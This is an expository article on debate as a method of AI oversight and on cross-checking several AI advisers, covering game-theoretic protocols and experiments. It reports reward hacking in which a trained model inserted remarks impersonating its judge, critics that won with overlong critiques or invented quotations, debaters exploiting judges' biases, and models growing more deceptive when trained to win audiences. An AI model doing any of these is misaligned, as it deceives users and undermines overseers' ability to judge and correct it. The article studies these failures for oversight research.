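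Vaccari uses the model to compare court procedures. Shin had earlier found that when evidence is fully verifiable, adversarial procedure, in which opposing parties present the case, works better than inquisitorial procedure. Vaccari shows that the ranking can reverse when parties can misreport at a cost. But *Information Validates the Prior* (2020) finds that in a related model, each speaker lies less when the others reveal more, so an extra speaker both adds information and reduces lying by the others.

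An AI debater is penalized for a lie only if the lie makes it more likely to lose, so the comparison with models in which lying itself is penalized is an analogy. The penalty depends on whether the opponent can find the lie and whether the judge will recognize it.

### Arguments too tangled to check

Bob may know that Alice's argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Alice claims that a huge number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that the number isn't prime, but there is no known fast method for finding its factors on an ordinary computer. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't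 tell which, so he can't show the judge where the error is.

This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which had appeared in experiments by 2020. One solution, published in 2024, requires Alice to write out a complete argument that a human could check, but this loses much of the benefit of examining only one disputed step.

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, divides her argument into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. He doesn't have to find the false claim. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She gains in proportion to his error if she is right, and loses in proportion to it if she is wrong.

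Suppose Alice makes ten claims, exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true but still says the argument as a whole fails. If Alice picks a claim at random and says that Bob's estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. On average she gains nothing, so hiding the error doesn't help her.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about this protocol. An honest prover with a sufficiently stable argument can win against any estimator. And for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator who does well on average over the questions, using not much more computing power than the prover. "Not much more" holds only if each step has few claims, because the estimator's work grows exponentially with their number. (A version from July 2026 corrects an error in the original main theorem, which had defined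 stability wrongly.)

A stable argument is one that small doubts about its parts can't overturn. If Alice says that 66 out of 99 studies support a drug, a few bad studies don't change the majority, but if she says that only 50 do, a single bad study can. The protocol rejects fragile arguments even when they are correct, because it can't distinguish them from false ones.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument is too fragile. Otherwise, he picks one of her claims to examine further. If Alice says that 66 of the 99 studies support the drug but in fact a majority don't, at least 17 of the 66 claims are false, so Bob has about a one in four chance of picking a false one at random.

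If each claim rests on another 99 in the same way, and each of those rests on 99 more, checking everything means checking 99³ claims, or almost a million. Bob's random path through the three levels leads to a false claim at least one time in 64, so he can catch a liar 99% of the time with about 300 repetitions.

In this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every question, not just on average. The truthful equilibria of cheap-talk games are much weaker because they require each expert to expect the other to be honest. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better without assuming more about how human judgments work.

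In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove that the judge needs to read only about 23 bits of a suitable debate to decide a question that a circuit with a million logic gates could answer. All these theorems assume that the judge answers the last, simplest question correctly.

### What happens when language models debate

In the first experiments, Irving and colleagues had two programs argue about which digit an image showed by revealing six of its pixels to a simple classifier. The classifier was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when the six pixels were chosen at random. The programs couldn't fake a pixel, so the setup was close to Milgrom and Roberts' case.

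Studies in 2022 found that short debates about a story didn't significantly help people answer questions about it. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), longer debates helped when the judges couldn't read the story and the debaters could quote from it. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found gains with language models in a similar setup, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that training models to debate increased those gains. Also in 2024, Kenton and colleagues found weaker and more mixed effects when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Some of the earlier gains may therefore have come from debaters showing the judge evidence, rather than from helping the judge reason about it.

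*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested the harder case, in which nothing is hidden. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The paper compared this setup with consultancy, in which the first model defends its answer without a critic.

In three of the five pairings of models, the critic raised a combined score for recognizing right and wrong answers by 7 to 16 points, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairings, which showed no benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections instead of checking them. This may explain why the critic didn't help, but five pairings are too few to confirm it.

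*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports the largest test of debate as a training method. The team trained a model, Alice, to solve competition-style math problems, using rewards from a weaker, fixed judge model. Without a critic, Alice learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions contained such remarks, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

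They then trained the same model to play a critic, Bob, who gained whatever Alice lost. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob, and it no longer collapsed as training continued. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the extra two points because nobody can tell when to stop training on tasks without known answers.

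Bob also needed a word limit. Without one, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, whether or not Alice was right. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to this kind of exploitation unless designers restrict the players. A limit of up to 150 words prevented the exploitation, but it also makes subtle errors harder to explain.

### Whether the cheap-talk results carry over

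In Krishna and Morgan's model, a rebuttal helps because the first expert gains from insisting on its advice only if it is honest. An AI debater rewarded for winning gains from insisting whether or not it is honest, so this mechanism doesn't carry over. In a debate, a rebuttal can help only by giving the judge something more to check.

The experiments fit this. Elasky and colleagues found no measurable change when they removed the rebuttals. Kenton and colleagues found no benefit from letting Alice reply when the judge could reason normally. When they prevented the judge from reasoning at length, Bob invented quotations and the judge often believed him. In that case, letting Alice reply improved the verdicts and her accuracy, and the judge paid more attention to the math.

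The result that like-minded experts add little is harder to apply. Alice and Bob were the same model, but opposing rewards made them opponents. Bob learned to attack correct solutions even when instructed to confirm them, and Alice learned to ignore an instruction to give wrong answers. This suggests that rewards can create the opposition that debate needs, although an instruction is a weak substitute for a goal the model has actually acquired. Two copies that shared such a goal could agree on a story, as like-minded experts can, and copies may also make the same mistakes.

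*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who don't know the judge's standards and have to learn them from verdicts. It proves that in some cases opposing debaters can never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters can learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

### Human judges

People seem to benefit at least modestly from reading debates between AI systems. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI consultant that argued for the right answer in half the cases didn't help. The debates corrected mistaken beliefs, but people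 were still only somewhat more accurate than if they had guessed at random.

AI judges started out more accurate, but their gains were less consistent. With no attempt to give them particular beliefs beforehand, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although this drop wasn't statistically significant.

Debaters can also influence people without offering better evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories, and found that jargon, padding and similar devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them. They selected debates in which these devices swayed at least one AI judge, so the result shows what a debater might gain by searching for judges' weaknesses rather than the effect of style in an ordinary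 debate.

Such errors could do lasting damage in training. Lechner and colleagues prove that, in some cases, debaters who would make d mistakes while learning from a perfect judge will make a number proportional to d times k if the judge gives k wrong verdicts. In standard online learning, where the learner normally sees the correct labels, k wrong labels need not cause many more than k mistakes in the long run. The result for debate concerns worst cases, but judges can err often. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people were still wrong 42% of the time after reading a debate.

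Several judges may do better than one. In the same study, weighted votes by groups of people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. None of the methods for combining AI judges produced a significant gain, even with more judges.

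## Cross-checking several AI advisers

People already cross-check AI advice. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined Reddit posts about AI legal advice. In fifteen of them (9.8%), the writer had asked several models, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, the same question to compare their answers. About thirty writers had asked Reddit users to check an AI answer.

A user who cross-checks several AI advisers is a decision-maker with several experts, any of which may be biased by its developer or its training. The most encouraging results for this setting assume that the experts know the same facts and don't coordinate, and that the decision-maker knows their biases. Most also require the biases to differ in direction.

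### Models that make the same mistakes

Language models learn from much of the same text, so they know many of the same facts, and they also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time. Picking among the wrong options at random would have given 33%, but some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even models with independent errors would match more often than that.

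Pairs of models from the same company shared more errors, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when their developers and designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with accuracy among 130 models. It compared only models from different developers and adjusted for accurate models agreeing more often anyway.

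The pattern also holds for much newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. The three were right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. On a second set of questions, about safety, they were right only 71% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.60. For five small open-weight models, the correlations were 0.20 and 0.29.

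If two models are each 92% accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, then when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. When the two models agree, the chance that they are right rises from 92% to about 95%. With independent errors, it would rise to more than 99%.

Some of these shared errors may be errors in the tests. If an answer key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. Such cases make up a larger share of the recorded errors of accurate models, which make few real mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions flawed questions as one possible reason GPT-4.1 and several Claude models confidently gave some of the same wrong answers.

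Forecasts look even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The comparison is rough because the human range comes from earlier research and because an event that surprises everyone raises the correlation for any group of forecasters.

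Shared mistakes don't stop a user from detecting slant. If all the models had the same false belief, the results on full revelation would apply to that belief, so the user could learn exactly what it is and would then share the error.

### What five advisers are worth

Suppose a user asks n models for a number and averages the answers. Each model's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The variance of the average is then

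σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

With five models and a correlation of 0.6 between their errors, the variance of the average error is 68% of a single model's. If the errors were independent, it would be 20%. Asking more models helps little, because the variance never falls below 60%. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a similar limit for the error rate of a group of equally correlated models.

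Averaging doesn't reduce a shared bias. In the running example, suppose each model's error has a standard deviation of 0.1 and all five models also lean upward by 0.1. A user who takes one model's answer at face value has an expected loss of 0.02, half from random error and half from the lean. Averaging all five lowers the loss only to 0.0168. If the models had independent errors and no lean, averaging would lower it to 0.002.

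*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough estimates of quantities. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59. In three of four data sets, averaging across 14 or 15 models reduced the typical bias little or not at all. If the biases had been independent, averaging would have cut the typical bias to about a quarter of its size.

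Dividing n by 1 + (n − 1)ρ gives the number of independent advisers that would be worth as much as the group. Five models with a correlation of 0.6 are worth about 1.5. Measured values are similar:

- Hossain's three leading models were worth 1.4.
- Nine AI judges were worth about two, according to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026).
- Five models that looked for cryptography in software packages were worth about 1.6, according to *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), though this calculation also counts agreement on right answers as dependence.

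A majority vote can do worse than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a user without an answer key couldn't tell which one.

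### Known, opposing and uncoordinated biases

Researchers can measure some biases. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers and found that each favored models whose mistakes resembled its own. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate. A user who knows this can give less weight to a model's approval of answers from a closely related model.

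A user who knows the size of a model's slant can subtract it. That fails against a strategic expert, who exaggerates more in response, but a deployed model doesn't change its weights when one user corrects for its bias. Measuring the slant is difficult because it requires questions with known answers, and the slant on those may differ from the slant on the question the user cares about. The min rule needs only a range of possible directions for each bias, but a user may not know even that.

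There is less evidence on whether the models' biases differ in direction. The rough estimates suggest that on factual questions they often don't. On matters of opinion, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well weighted combinations of models' survey answers could reproduce the answers of different groups of Americans. Combinations worked much better than any single model, so the models differ in useful ways. Among political groups, very conservative people were consistently the hardest to match. One explanation is that most of the models' answers fall on the same side of this group's views, in which case its members can't rely on the models' biases to cancel out.

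Models from rival developers don't normally exchange messages while a user questions them separately. But models with the same slant will still give matching false answers, which look just like collusion to the user. None of these studies tests whether rival models would coordinate their answers if they had the chance.

### Competition between misaligned providers

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) ask when competition between providers, none of whom shares the user's goals, benefits the user as much as one perfectly aligned model would.

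Let u(a, y) be the user's payoff from action a in state y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be provider i's payoff, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The main assumption is that some weighted average of the providers' payoffs stays close to the user's. Formally, there are weights wᵢ that are at least zero and sum to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and state

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

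The user doesn't have to know the weights or compute the average. It is enough that suitable weights exist.

Each provider first chooses how its model will converse in every situation. The user learns these rules, questions all the models in private and takes the best action given the answers. If a single perfectly aligned model could lead the user to the best action, then in every Nash equilibrium among the providers, the user's expected payoff is at most 2ε below what the aligned model would give. Most full-revelation results for cheap talk are weaker, since they show only that a good equilibrium exists alongside the babbling one.

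Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults models sponsored by drug companies. In a version with two companies, exactly one of drugs A and B suits the patient, and the doctor gains 1 from prescribing it. Each company also gains 1 when the patient gets the right drug, and a further 2 when the patient gets its own drug. These payoffs go above 1 to keep the numbers simple. Each company always prefers to sell its own drug, but the average of their payoffs is 2 after a right prescription and 1 after a wrong one, which is the doctor's payoff plus 1. The condition therefore holds exactly, with ε equal to zero.

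Now suppose the doctor prescribes the wrong drug 20% of the time. If either company switched to a model that always named the right drug, the doctor would always prescribe correctly. Each company would gain 0.2 from the better prescriptions, and any gain in sales for one would be an equal loss for the other. Their combined payoff would rise by 0.4, so at least one would gain by switching. The original situation was therefore not an equilibrium. The general proof works the same way, by adding up the providers' gains from switching to the model that is best for the user.

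For hearing both sides to help, each provider has to take the other into account. In another of Collina and colleagues' examples, a prosecutor and a defense lawyer advise a judge on a defendant who is guilty with probability 2/3. Suppose each lawyer chooses a strategy as if the other didn't exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defense lawyer says "innocent" for every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones, which is just informative enough for the judge to acquit. A third of all verdicts are then wrongful acquittals. The judge's payoff is 5/3 out of a possible 2, the same as from convicting everyone without advice.

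### Why cheap talk gives a different answer

The theorem depends on providers committing to how their models converse. With that commitment, the two drug companies reveal everything to the doctor. If they could instead choose each answer after learning which drug was right, each would recommend its own drug either way, like the debaters arguing about a hidden coin, and the doctor would learn nothing.

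Collina and colleagues argue that a deployed model is a kind of commitment, because training a new one is slow and expensive. This is reasonable for a model with fixed weights that starts each conversation afresh. They acknowledge that cheap talk may become more relevant as AI agents remember more and adapt over time. The theorem also assumes that the user knows how every model behaves and draws the right conclusions from the models' answers, which is demanding for someone comparing two chatbots.

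The condition on preferences differs from Battaglini's too. With squared-distance losses, an expert with bias vector bᵢ has the payoff

−|y − θ − bᵢ|² = −|y − θ|² + 2bᵢ·(y − θ) − |bᵢ|².

The first term is the decision-maker's own payoff and the last is a constant. A weighted average of the experts' payoffs therefore matches the decision-maker's only if the middle terms cancel, so the weighted biases must sum to zero.

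With two biased experts, a weighted average of the biases can be zero only if they point in exactly opposite directions, such as (3, 0) and (−6, 0) with weights of 2/3 and 1/3. Battaglini's method fails for this pair because it needs biases that lie along different lines. It works for (3, 0) and (3, 4), but no weighted average of those biases is zero. Adding the third expert who protected against collusion, with bias (−6, −4), satisfies both conditions.

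### How far the condition has been tested

In their first tests, Collina and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini to judge 1,000 ethical scenarios and to rate films, using 100 rewordings of the instructions to stand in for 100 imperfectly aligned models. The target for ethics was the model's own judgments under the original prompt, and the target for films was the average rating people gave them. The best weighted average of the 100 rewordings had about half the squared error of the best single rewording on ethics, and about a quarter of it on films. The weights mattered on films, where a simple average did worse than the best single rewording.

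They also computed equilibria for small games with up to six providers, in which the user chooses one model after comparing them all. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and most of the gain often came from adding the second provider. The 2026 conference abstract of *Emergent Alignment via Competition* reports that competition didn't always help when the condition failed, and that weighted averages of models' opinions matched survey answers better than any single model did.

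These tests support the assumption that suitable weights can exist, but they don't show that real providers compete as the theory describes. One argument for the assumption is that developers may all aim for the user's goals and miss in random directions. Collina and colleagues prove that such misses average out if there are enough models. With ten possible actions and ten states, their formula requires 415 models to be 95% sure that ε is at most 0.1. It also requires the misses to be independent, which is hard to believe given the measurements of shared errors.

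### Personalized models

Their 2026 follow-up considers many users who want different things. If each provider can tailor its model to each user, competition protects every user under a condition much like the original one. If each provider must offer everyone the same model, there can be an equilibrium in which nobody learns anything.

Suppose there are two providers and two users, Ann and Ben. The first provider gains 1 if Ann makes the right choice and 2 if Ben does nothing because he lacks information. The second provider gains 1 if Ben makes the right choice and 2 if Ann does nothing because she lacks information. If both models are public, informing one user informs the other, so each provider prefers to say nothing and gain 2. With personalized models, the first provider informs Ann and the second informs Ben. Both users are then better off, but each provider gains only 1.

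The result again assumes that users know how the models offered to them behave. In the survey data, the condition for personalized models appears easier to meet than the stronger condition that protects users of a common model. Fitting errors were 30% to 40% larger for the stronger condition. A typical single provider served some groups very poorly, but adding one or two more helped considerably.

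### When models compete for approval

In these models, a provider can win a user over by being more useful. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied what happens when language models have to win over an audience that can't check their claims. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people who chose between pairs of messages, and the training reinforced the winning ones. GPT-4o then checked the messages for misleading or invented claims.

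The table gives the results for the training method that also taught the models to predict the audience's comments. A model no better than its untrained version would win 50% of the time.

| Model and task | Wins against untrained version | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
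| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Most of the rates remained low, and Llama's social media posts became more accurate. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won almost no extra customers, so the audience didn't always reward the deception. The improvement in appeal carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 56.2% of 925 choices.

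El and Zou's finding doesn't contradict Collina and colleagues' theorem, because the audience chose the more appealing message without knowing which was more accurate. The theorem requires an honest model to win the user over, or at least to change what the user does. If users can't recognize honesty, a provider has less to gain from it. How well each result applies to a real market therefore depends on how well users can tell good advice from attractive advice, which probably varies a lot between tasks such as writing code and choosing a medical treatment.

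### Consulting several models in practice

The theory supports asking each model separately, in a new conversation that doesn't mention the other answers. When experts know the same things, one who has seen the first report can go along with a convenient falsehood. Asking separately doesn't remove errors the models share, however, since the studies that measured those errors also collected the answers separately. Showing one model's answer to another may help if they have different information, such as when only one has read a particular document.

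A user can also ask for criticism after collecting the separate answers. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared models' reviews of their own work with reviews by other models. About 28% of the problems that other models reported were real, compared with 25% in self-reviews. The other models labeled more of the real problems as major or critical, but they also did this with more of their false alarms. A second model's objection is therefore worth checking, although most such objections were wrong.

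Users can also ask each model about matters on which its provider has nothing to gain. Someone buying a phone and a laptop could ask the phone maker's model about laptops and the laptop maker's model about phones. This is Battaglini's idea, and students in Taiwan used it successfully when each expert could speak about only one issue. None of the studies of AI models described here tests this approach, and it requires the user to know what each provider wants.

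Consulting AI models from different providers is a sensible precaution against commercial or political slant, since different owners are more likely to have conflicting interests. It helps less against ordinary mistakes. In Hossain and colleagues' main comparison, errors were about as correlated among leading models from different providers (0.42) as among three models from Google (0.40).

Mixing leading models with small open-weight ones gave more independent evidence, because the correlation between a leading model's errors and a small model's was only 0.07. But the small models made many more mistakes. On the first set of questions, a vote of six leading models and five small ones was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a vote of GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok alone. On the safety questions, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed group did better, with 71.3% compared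 with 68.0%.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of questions with trusted answers to find out how accurate each model is and which mistakes the models share. An ordinary user can do this roughly with questions from a field they know well. For important questions, they can then check an independent source, such as the text of the law, especially when the models disagree.
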